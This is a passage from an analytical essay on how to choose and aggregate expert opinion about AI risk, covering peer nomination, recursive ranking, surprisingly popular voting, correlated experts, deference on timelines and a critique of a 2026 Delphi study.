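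Organisers can use citation counts to rank people without asking for anyone's opinion. Müller and Bostrom used them to choose their group of 100 most-cited authors, whom they describe as older and more senior than the average academic, with many from the United States. The technology talk show TBPN combined citations with opinion for its Metis List of the top 100 AI researchers. According to TBPN Digest's *TBPN launches the Metis List ranking the world's top 100 AI researchers* (2025), the show began with 5,000 names from Google Scholar and narrowed them down with help from contacts at major AI companies. The list ranked Alan Turing, who died in 1954, sixth, which illustrates how a fair ranking of influence on the field can be a poor guide to whom to ask about next year's models.

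Some online forums give more weight to votes from users with a good reputation. On LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers post, users earn karma from other people's upvotes, and a strong vote from someone with a lot of karma counts several times as much as a newcomer's. This stops a crowd of new arrivals from deciding which posts do well. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* objects that the weighting also teaches everyone that the "big names" are always right, and suggests sorting comments by unweighted votes as a mild remedy.

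In recursive ranking, a vote counts for more if the person casting it has votes from highly ranked people. Google's PageRank ranked web pages this way, treating links as votes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Eigenmorality* how to calculate the ranks even though the definition sounds circular. Everyone starts with equal credit and passes it to the people they vote for, over and over, until the totals stop changing.

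Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, used a similar method to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. Their trust scores are based on a record of performance, each user's history of uploads. Experts who nominate one another usually have no such record to go on, at least for questions about the long-run future of AI.

*EigenBench* (2025) applied recursive ranking to a panel of language models, which judged how well one another's answers fitted a written set of values. The method seems not to have gone beyond a prototype for human experts on AI. In a discussion titled *Alignment Fellowship*, a donor proposed paying about three people to work on AI alignment, chosen by a vote of Alignment Forum members. A commenter recommended EigenTrust instead and built a demonstration. Others warned that a vote would become a popularity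 contest and that researchers would spend their time campaigning.

### How 20 people can outrank 80

Let N be the number of experts, wᵢ the weight of expert i, and nⱼ the number of people whom expert j names. The recursive rule is:

wᵢ = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ (wⱼ / nⱼ), summed over every j who names i

Each nominator's weight is split equally among the people they name. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, is the share of weight passed on through nominations. The rest, usually 15%, is divided equally among everyone in each round, which prevents a closed group from collecting all the weight.

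Suppose a field has 100 experts, 20 in camp A and 80 in camp B. Each member of A names ten people, nine of them in A. Each member of B names three, one of them in A. The members of A then receive 180 nominations from their own camp and 80 from B, an average of 13 each. The members of B receive 160 from their own camp and 20 from A, an average of 2.25. If nominations are spread evenly within each camp, a panel of the 20 most-nominated experts will consist entirely of members of A.

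For recursive ranking, let a be A's share of the total weight. Without damping, A keeps 90% of its own weight in each round and receives a third of B's:

a = 0.9a + (1 − a) / 3, so a = 0.77

A fifth of the experts end up with 77% of the weight. With damping, A also gets its 20% share of the weight that goes to everyone:

a = 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × [0.9a + (1 − a) / 3], so a = 0.60

A would still fill the panel, because each of its members has about six times the weight of a member of B. If the rule gave each nominee the nominator's full weight instead of splitting it, A's share would rise to 88%.

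The number of people in each camp doesn't appear in the undamped equation. A's share depends only on what fraction of its nominations each camp gives to the other, so a camp of ten people with the same habits would also end up with 77%. Changing those habits has a large effect:

| Who names whom | A's share, no damping | A's share, d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 77% | 60% |
| A's members name only each other | 100% | 72% |
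| B's members name only each other | 0% | 13% |

The second row shows that a camp gains by refusing to name outsiders. The third shows that this isn't enough without outside support. If B ignores A, recursive ranking gives A less than its 20% share of the field, whereas a raw count would still give A's members nine nominations each and B's members 3.25 each. Recursive ranking therefore gives some protection against a clique that nobody else respects, but none against a clique that is also well known.

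A large camp can also dominate a peer ranking through its numbers. Aaronson, who was scoring moral behaviour rather than expertise, imagines that 98% of people are nice to each other and cruel to the other 2%, who are cruel in return. His calculation rates the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. An equivalent ranking of experts would rate a few isolated dissenters as incompetent, whatever the quality of their arguments.

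### The case for trusting peers

A defender of peer ranking can point out that members of B, who have no obvious reason to flatter A, gave each member of A four nominations and each member of B two. A's members might have earned their lead by knowing the subject better. The field's other 80 experts have probably read A's papers and argued with its members at conferences, so they know things about them that an organiser can't learn from a list of publications.

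However, B's members may have thought of famous people first. Nominations are evidence of competence only to the extent that competent people are more likely to get them, and a famous but mistaken researcher might get just as many. The example's numbers would be the same under either explanation, so finding out which is right requires comparing experts' reputations with their accuracy.

### Testing reputation against accuracy

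*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) studied peer ratings among 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and similar fields. Six workshops in Australia and New Zealand each brought together 13 to 25 people, ranging from relative novices to veterans of 40 years or more. Participants briefly described their backgrounds, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions. They answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, discussed the group's answers, and answered again. The correct answers were known from sources such as unpublished experiments.

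Workshop participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Across all the workshops, self-ratings and peer ratings had a correlation of 0.85. They agreed even where most of them hadn't met before and had only introductions of about a minute to judge by. In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher ratings from their peers. The raters seem to have relied on the same visible credentials, so their agreement is weak evidence that they could recognise good judgement.

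Ratings were a weak guide to accuracy. Before discussion, the higher-rated people were closer to the truth in four workshops and further from it in two. After discussion they were closer in five, though in one of those the correlation was almost zero. None of the 12 correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status can't identify the most accurate people, and that the only way to find them is to test everyone.

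Their data are slightly more favourable to peer ratings than that. In a group of 20, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so these workshops could easily have missed a modest one. The average of the six correlations, weighted towards larger groups, is about 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after it, with higher-rated experts tending to be more accurate. Both averages fall just short of significance. If the true correlation is around 0.2, peers can recognise accuracy slightly better than chance, but their ratings explain only about 4% of the variation in it.

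An organiser who relied on the most respected person in the room would usually have gained nothing, because the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as that person's, or more accurate, in all but one of the six workshops. The exception was a workshop on risk analysis, where the most respected participant was the second most accurate and slightly beat the group average. But Burgman and colleagues compared the group's answers after discussion with the individual's answers before it. Discussion improved accuracy in every workshop, so part of the group's advantage came from answering a second time.

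Later work on economists had a similar result. Researchers asked about 200 academics to forecast the results of an experiment on effort and incentives, and neither academic rank nor citations predicted who would forecast well.

These tests used questions whose answers someone could eventually check, mostly in fields with plenty of data. Peers might be better at recognising skill in AI research than in weed ecology, since benchmark results make some kinds of success easy to see. They could also be worse at recognising who judges long-run risk well, because nobody's predictions about it have been tested yet. Neither possibility justifies giving one expert six times the weight of another based on nominations.

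### The surprisingly popular answer

Organisers can ask experts to predict their peers' answers instead of rating their peers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. They then pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

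Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong. People who say yes have no reason to expect disagreement, so the average prediction of how many people will say yes is too high.

Prelec and colleagues model this with two possible worlds. In the actual world, 60% of people say yes. If Philadelphia really were the capital, 90% would. People know both percentages but not which world they are in. Suppose they begin by thinking the two equally likely and treat their own answer as a piece of evidence:

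- Someone who says yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. That person predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, for "yes".
- Someone who says no puts the chance at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%.

With 60 people saying "yes" and 40 saying "no", the average prediction for "yes" is 73%. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, because it got 40% of the votes and the average prediction for it was 27%.

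The result doesn't depend on the 50:50 starting point. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) explains that, with two possible worlds, the average prediction always lies between the vote shares in the two worlds. "Yes" is more common in the world where it is correct, so its vote share will be above the prediction in that world and below it in the other. People's tendency to expect others to agree with them doesn't undermine the result either. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that it is rational to treat one's own answer as a sample of one from the population.

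People might misreport their predictions to help a favoured answer win. The Bayesian truth serum, an earlier scoring system, discourages this. It rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia case, "no" scores about +0.4 and "yes" about −0.2. If everyone else is honest, people do best on average by being honest too. Organisers can calculate the scores without knowing the right answer, so the system is attractive for questions about AI that nobody can settle yet.

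Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 yes-or-no items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% on US state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split, so their predictions added little information. On the 290 items for which people had stated their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

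The results for art show that a majority vote of specialists can be less accurate than the average specialist. Professionals judged whether 20th-century artworks had sold for more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect required only about 25% of the votes, rather than half, for a verdict of "expensive".

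### When everyone shares the error

The rule can do no better than the evidence people have. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". That wording is sensible for questions about AI too, although it makes the limit explicit without removing it.

If every doctor had believed the old consensus that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, and had expected every other doctor to believe it, the surprisingly popular answer would have been the same as the popular one. If 5% had known of evidence for bacteria and predicted 5% support for that answer, while the rest predicted 1%, the average prediction would have been 1.2% and "bacteria" would have won. But the rule would also pick the view of any other group of 5% that the remaining 95% underestimate, including cranks.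 In theory, the rule works because people know how many would agree with a claim if it were true and how many if it were false, but AI researchers don't know this about extinction risk.

Self-selection causes a further problem. In the earlier mass-mailing example, 40% of researchers held a view, but 50% of respondents did. If everyone had correctly predicted 40%, the view would have looked surprisingly popular whether or not it was true. Organisers could ask people to predict respondents' answers rather than the profession's, but they would then have to guess who else had replied.

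The simple rule can also fail when there are more than two possible answers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) gives an example with three answers in which the rule picks a wrong one, although Prelec and colleagues have a more complicated version that covers multiple-choice questions in theory. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the approach to rankings. For a survey on AI risk, predictions about peers are probably most useful for showing how well researchers know their own field's opinions. If an answer wins only because people didn't expect it, it is better to examine the minority's reasons than to present that answer as the survey's main finding.

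### Checks on a nominated panel

Organisers who use nominations should publish the network of who named whom. *Eigendemocracy* (2014) quotes Aaronson's argument that people with an agenda would build a "parallel world" of mutual trust, but that anyone could see how cut off it was from everyone else. In the two-camp example, a reader would see that only 20 of A's 200 nominations went outside the camp. People may hesitate to leave out a friend or a boss if their choices will be public, so organisers can replace names with codes and release the network after finalising the panel. Readers may still guess some names in a small field.

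Everyone should be allowed to make the same number of nominations. If A's members could name only three people each, in the same proportions as before, the average number of nominations they receive would fall from 13 to 6.7, while B's average would fall only from 2.25 to about 2.1. This would remove the advantage of naming more people, but A's members would still fill the panel. The cap would change nothing under recursive ranking, which already splits each person's weight among the people they name.

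The choice of first nominators, or seeds, matters at least as much. A snowball sample that starts with one member of A gets ten names, nine of them in A. Those ten people then make 93 nominations, 82 of them (88%) for A. If the sample starts with one member of B, the second round produces 16 nominations, 11 of them (69%) for A. Recursive ranking is just as sensitive if the 15% of weight normally shared among everyone goes to chosen seeds instead. A ends up with 84% if all the seeds are in A and 55% if they are all in B.

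Organisers should start with several initial nominators who have no employer, co-author or training programme in common, and run the process separately from each. People who are nominated in most of the runs have support beyond one circle. If the panel changes completely from run to run, it mainly reflects the organisers' choice of initial nominators. One commenter on *Alignment Fellowship* suggested using about ten nominators who differ from one another, don't know who the others are, and make equal numbers of nominations. The donor replied that picking the ten would mean deferring largely to consensus opinion.

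Putting a panel's questions to a wider group can also reveal that the panel is skewed. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* polled a panel of 15 alignment researchers, then put the same questions to anyone in the community who wanted to answer, with a report comparing the results to follow. Open polls have their own selection problems, but a large gap between the two results would be a reason to check how the panel was chosen.

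If the workshop evidence generalises, organisers lose little by using nominations only to find candidates and then choosing among them at random. In the two-camp example, nearly everyone would probably receive at least one nomination, so drawing 20 nominees at random would select about four members of A instead of 20.

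## Counting independent opinions within one community

A panel drawn at random can still contain far fewer independent opinions than people. In Goldman's example, the agreement of a guru's blind followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. Most experts fall somewhere between such followers and people who have worked everything out alone, and a simple formula covers these cases.

### The effective number of opinions

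Suppose N experts each estimate some quantity, such as the year in which AI will reach a milestone. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates then has this variance:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For n fully independent experts, the variance would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of opinions:

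effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The idea goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), whose *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* by Broomell and Budescu explains, Clemen and Winkler compared someone who consults correlated experts with someone who consults independent ones, and worked out when the two would be equally uncertain.

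| Experts asked | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit (1/ρ) | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The limit exists because each expert's error has one part that all the experts share and another that is unique to that expert. Averaging cancels the individual parts but not the shared part, and ρ is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit for experts who give probabilities instead of quantities. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) write that one more correlated expert usually adds very little information.

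Economists can check forecasts against real outcomes. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averaging forecasts from more professional forecasters improves accuracy, but with sharply diminishing gains. It attributes this pattern to the size of the forecasters' errors and how dependent those errors are on one another.

Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of human extinction, because the errors are unknown. The spread of answers doesn't reveal it, since a shared bias moves all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of people working on AI safety and governance whose estimates of an AI-related catastrophe ranged from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%. They also had no common view of what would go wrong, and gave roughly equal probabilities to scenarios as different as runaway superintelligence and a war between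 countries. Disagreement this wide means the individual part of the error is large, so ρ is unlikely to be close to 1. But it could easily be 0.1 or 0.3, and a hundred such people would then count as about nine independent opinions at 0.1, or about three at 0.3.

### Jury theorems

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting majorities dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If members vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. When each member has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time.

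It is doubtful that experts in one community form their opinions independently. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann warn in *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) that a secret ballot does not guarantee independence. People who never speak to each other may still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or used the same methods.

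Suppose all the experts on a question read the same body of evidence, which has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. Each expert is right 80% of the time when the evidence is good and 20% of the time when it is misleading, or 62% overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 experts would be right 99% of the time. But because they share the evidence, the majority almost always follows it and is right only 70% of the time. Adding a thousand more experts wouldn't help. The correlation between any two experts being right is 0.32, which gives the 101 experts an effective sample size of about three. A majority of three independent experts, each with a 62% chance of being right, would be right 68% of the time, close to the 70% for the full group.

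Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels are in this position. But the political economist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still be more accurate than a single voter if the average correlation between votes is low enough.

One way to satisfy the independence assumption in Condorcet's theorem is to consider each possible body of evidence separately, since the experts' remaining errors may well be independent once the evidence is fixed. But the theorem then requires experts to be right more often than not even when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Its solution is to assume only that experts tend to be competent, so that, for example, situations in which they are 70% likely to be right are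 at least as common as situations in which they are 70% likely to be wrong. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but they don't become infallible.

### Shared funders, forums and training

Researchers on AI risk share several influences that could make their errors correlate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes many of them. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". A small circle of donors linked to effective altruism also funds two similar training programmes, MATS and ARENA. Many researchers post their findings on LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum, where new members must win the trust of existing ones. The researchers are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and colleagues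 are often also friends or partners. Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, which didn't prevent it from publishing this criticism.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how these connections hold the field together. They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Their paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

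Three members of a student club might learn about AI from the same book and websites, then go on to work at an AI company, a university and a think tank. A survey would probably count them as an industry researcher, an academic and a policy expert. If they gave similar answers, the organisers might report agreement across sectors, even though all three had learned from the same sources. Comparing employers isn't enough to detect this kind of dependence.

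Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture but don't measure how correlated its members' errors are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats their study as a warning of "monoculture" and proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge their claims. This would add independent opinions only if outsiders checked the materials.

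### Whom people defer to on timelines

People also adopt forecasts directly from one another. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote a date for advanced AI have worked it out themselves. They may be treating each other's dates as separate evidence when their information all comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Hearing the same estimate from many people could then make a community far too confident in it.

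The post advertised a short survey asking whom people deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered. Respondents most often named themselves, meaning their own independent view, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them, or more.

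The organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster, along with Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates when AI will arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with that of biological systems such as the brain. Three of the five most-named people therefore counted as roughly one source.

Anyone could answer the survey, so it doesn't represent even the users of those forums. It also didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name. Respondents may have overstated their independence, since these circles admire people who have their own views. One respondent later suspected that their "inside view" had come largely from the people around them. The names are also out of date. Cotra has since written of deferring heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, because they have more hands-on experience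 with the latest systems, so anyone still deferring to Cotra is partly deferring to those engineers.

Deference can improve each person's forecast and still make the group's average worse. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of each other's forecasts before reporting their own. As a simple case, suppose ten experts start with independent and equally accurate estimates. Nine of them see the tenth's estimate and report the midpoint between it and their own. This halves the error variance of each of their nine forecasts. But the tenth expert's estimate then makes up 55% of the group's average, and each of the other original estimates makes up 5%. The average is about as accurate as that of three independent experts instead of ten.

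Averaging two equally good estimates was a sensible way for the nine experts to improve their own. The organisers caused the loss by collecting the estimates after the experts had combined them. If they had also asked for the original estimates, they could have done the averaging themselves without counting anyone several times.

### How arguments are selected

Experts who study the arguments for themselves still make the same error if the available arguments are lopsided. People who find the case for an AI catastrophe convincing may spend years refining it and answering objections, while those who find it silly will probably work on something else and leave their objections rough. A newcomer then finds a large, polished literature on one side and scattered remarks on the other.

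The imbalance can be large even if both sides have equally strong cases. Suppose each side has 20 good arguments to discover, and each year of work uncovers 5% of those that remain. Believers who have put in 50 years of work between them will have found about 18 of their arguments, while sceptics who have put in only five will have found four or five. Even a hundred fair readers would all conclude that the believers had the better case.

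Debate doesn't correct this. Newcomers tend to have different reasons for doubting the danger, so a well-prepared insider can answer them one at a time without ever facing their objections together. Religious apologists similarly have replies ready for objections that most atheists have never developed further. But defenders of evolution also have ready answers to creationists, so a large stock of arguments isn't a sign that a view is wrong. The imbalance in preparation does weaken the defence that specialists have weighed both sides and found their own stronger.

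A commenter on Clarke's post points out that people who hear a forecast along with technical reasons for it may think the reasons persuaded them, when they mostly trusted the speaker. They suggest asking whether the speaker would have mentioned the counterarguments.

The experiment proposed earlier, in which researchers study the best arguments from both sides, would have the same imbalance unless its organisers first paid capable sceptics to spend as long on their case as the believers had spent on theirs.

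### Sceptics and company staff

Communities that doubt AI risk can depend just as heavily on a few sources. Many AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination by existing systems, regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Across both fields, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. This is higher than either separate figure because a collaboration between the fields lowers both fields' percentages but counts only once in the total.

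These percentages probably exaggerate the separation. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the papers they have written, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to get the same label. The three figures also match a calculation that leaves out authors who had worked on both subjects, who made up 51% of the network. The comparison between the fields is more useful, since both went through the same test and came out nearly equally insular. Neither field's figure measures how far its members' errors correlate.

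People can also depend on a source by reacting against it. Another commenter on Clarke's post calls this "anti-deference", and worries that AI safety researchers may become surer that AGI is near whenever a critic such as Gary Marcus says it isn't. Sceptics might do the same, dismissing a danger mainly because effective altruists believe in it. If a hundred people form their opinions by rejecting the same opponent, their errors will correlate just as if they had followed the same leader.

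Employees of one AI company share unpublished results and often a financial stake in its success. Around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish and post, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A count of published opinions from such a company therefore partly reflects what its reviewers allowed.

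A financial stake in an AI company could lead people to understate the technology's risks or to overstate them. Company leaders have sometimes warned of catastrophe and then argued that they should build the technology before someone less careful does. Either way, a thousand employees could have excellent evidence about the next year's progress and still count as only a few independent opinions on whether the company's work is safe.

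### When dependence does little harm

A defender of expert consensus can reply that all scientists share evidence and that this is harmless when the evidence is good. In the jury example, if the shared evidence pointed to the right answer 98% of the time instead of 70%, the majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time, even though their opinions would still not be independent. This reply works well for questions about what current systems can do, where everyone relies on the same test results and anyone can repeat the tests. It works less well for questions about extinction, where the shared evidence consists largely of arguments that went through the selection described above.

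Deference can be reasonable, and some philosophers think it adds more evidence than Goldman allowed. David Coady argues that choosing whom to believe takes some skill, so when many people choose the same authority, that is evidence that the authority is reliable. Jennifer Lackey argues that people who rely on someone else may still have checked that person's reliability and watched for signs of error. Their agreement is then some evidence, because they could have withheld it.

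A third commenter on Clarke's post describes a case where deference worked. In 2018 more than a dozen people said that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them, and those people had heard it partly from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached that level about a year later. The dozen were right to trust their source, but a pollster who recorded their forecasts would have had little more than one independent opinion.

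By Goldman's test, deference adds evidence to the extent that people would have been less likely to trust the source if it were wrong. Workshops run by Burgman and colleagues suggest that experts are only slightly better than chance at recognising which of their peers are accurate. People who defer to a source therefore add some evidence through their choice of whom to trust, but much less than the same number of people who reached the conclusion separately.

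### Grouping respondents by source

Organisers can't calculate ρ for a question that nobody can check yet, but they can find out where their respondents' opinions came from:

1. Ask for two answers to the main question. The first should be the view respondents would hold on their own evidence, ignoring what other people think. The second should be their final view after taking everyone else into account. People find the two hard to separate, so "I have no view of my own" should be an option.
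2. Ask which people, reports or websites influenced the answer most, and roughly how much weight each one had. Ask as well about employers, funders and training programmes.
3. Group respondents by their main source, using rules fixed in advance. If one source itself relies on another, as Cotra now relies on engineers at METR and Redwood, the two belong together.
4. Report each group's size and answers before any overall figure.

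Suppose 100 respondents estimate the chance of a catastrophe, with these invented results:

| Main source | Respondents | Average estimate | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 60 | 20% | 3.2 |
| Report B | 25 | 8% | 3.0 |
| No shared source | 15 | 6% | 15 |

The simple average is 15%. Weighting each group by its effective number lowers it to 8%, because the 60 people who relied on report A together count for less than the 15 who shared no source. If ρ were 0.1, the weighted average would be 10%.

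The weighted figures are rough because they assume that the three groups are independent and that every respondent is equally accurate. The 15 may lack a shared source because they have read very little. The separate averages don't depend on those assumptions, and they show that the high overall figure comes mostly from people who trusted one report. If all three groups had averaged about 15%, their agreement would be much stronger evidence, provided reports A and B hadn't drawn on the same earlier work.

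## Running and judging a Delphi study

Experts who share sources have interdependent opinions even before anyone surveys them. A Delphi study deliberately adds to this dependence by showing panellists one another's answers and letting them revise their own. The method's inventors hoped panellists would learn from each other without the pressures of a meeting. The final percentages can't show whether they did, because agreement also rises when dissenters give in or drop out.

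### How the method works

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave its aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and later questionnaires narrowed the range to 167–360. Nobody has been able to check whether the narrower range was right.

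A typical study goes like this:

1. Panellists answer a questionnaire separately and explain their answers.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons but without names.
3. Panellists answer the same questions again, changing their answers if they wish.
4. The organisers repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach a stopping point, then report the group's average or median.

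Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires, in which people whose answers fell outside the middle half were invited to defend or reconsider them.

Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) listed three basic features of a Delphi study: anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's opinion. Each should remove some of the faults of ordinary meetings, which *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews. Groups often follow their most dominant or dogmatic members, and anonymity makes those members harder to identify. It also helps people who are too anxious to disagree in front of strangers. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so asking each person for written reasons may bring out facts that only one of them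 has. Because the organisers calculate the result from individual answers, nobody has to agree to a joint statement, which reduces the temptation to put harmony ahead of accuracy.

Controlled feedback also gives the organisers a good deal of power, since they usually choose which reasons to pass on, and the stopping rule gives them more. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critical review for RAND, noted that the director typically stops when further rounds no longer bring much convergence, and decides when that is. A safer rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance, or to stop when people no longer change their answers, even if they are split 50–50.

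None of these features affects who is on the panel.

### The 2026 study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, covered 24 risks ranging from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons. A team led from MIT and the University of Queensland ran three online rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Panellists saw other people's comments and charts of the group's answers, with summaries above them. An AI had written the summary on a sample page that the team published. Showing the comments too was a good precaution, because panellists could check the summary against them.

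For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

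The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts who chose it as their area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
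| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

These are averages, so most panellists may not have given such answers. If one panellist in five had given catastrophe a 70% chance and everyone else had given it 5%, the average would be 18%. The team reports that experts did "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. It is therefore fair to say that the experts' average estimate was 18%, but not that they agreed on a figure of about 18%.

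The answer format may also have raised the figures. A panellist with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. Panellists clearly did more than this, since their averages varied between risks and fell with mitigations. But people who start from an even spread and adjust too little will still give too much weight to extreme outcomes. The team could test for this by giving a random half of a future panel a scale with more levels below catastrophe.

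### Who joined and what they rated

The team recruited through an email list, nominations by participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. It tracked responses only for the first two. Of the 826 people it invited through those two channels, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so, 40% of the panel, came through the public form or untracked outreach, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them.

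The team acknowledges that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general. Comparing the answers of the 163 with those of the 109 would be a useful check. If they were similar, the public form probably added little bias, although the invited people also chose whether to reply.

Panellists then chose which risks they knew enough about to rate. The number who chose each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. Letting panellists choose kept them from guessing about subjects they had never studied. But the team acknowledges that specialists may be unusually worried about their own areas.

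Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, at 12%, but only an eighth of the panel had chosen it. If the other 238 people would have given it an average of 4%, the whole panel's average would be 5%. Those 238 might have known too little to give useful answers. Still, a ranking of risks compares answers from different groups of people, so a risk could rank higher because its specialists are more easily alarmed.

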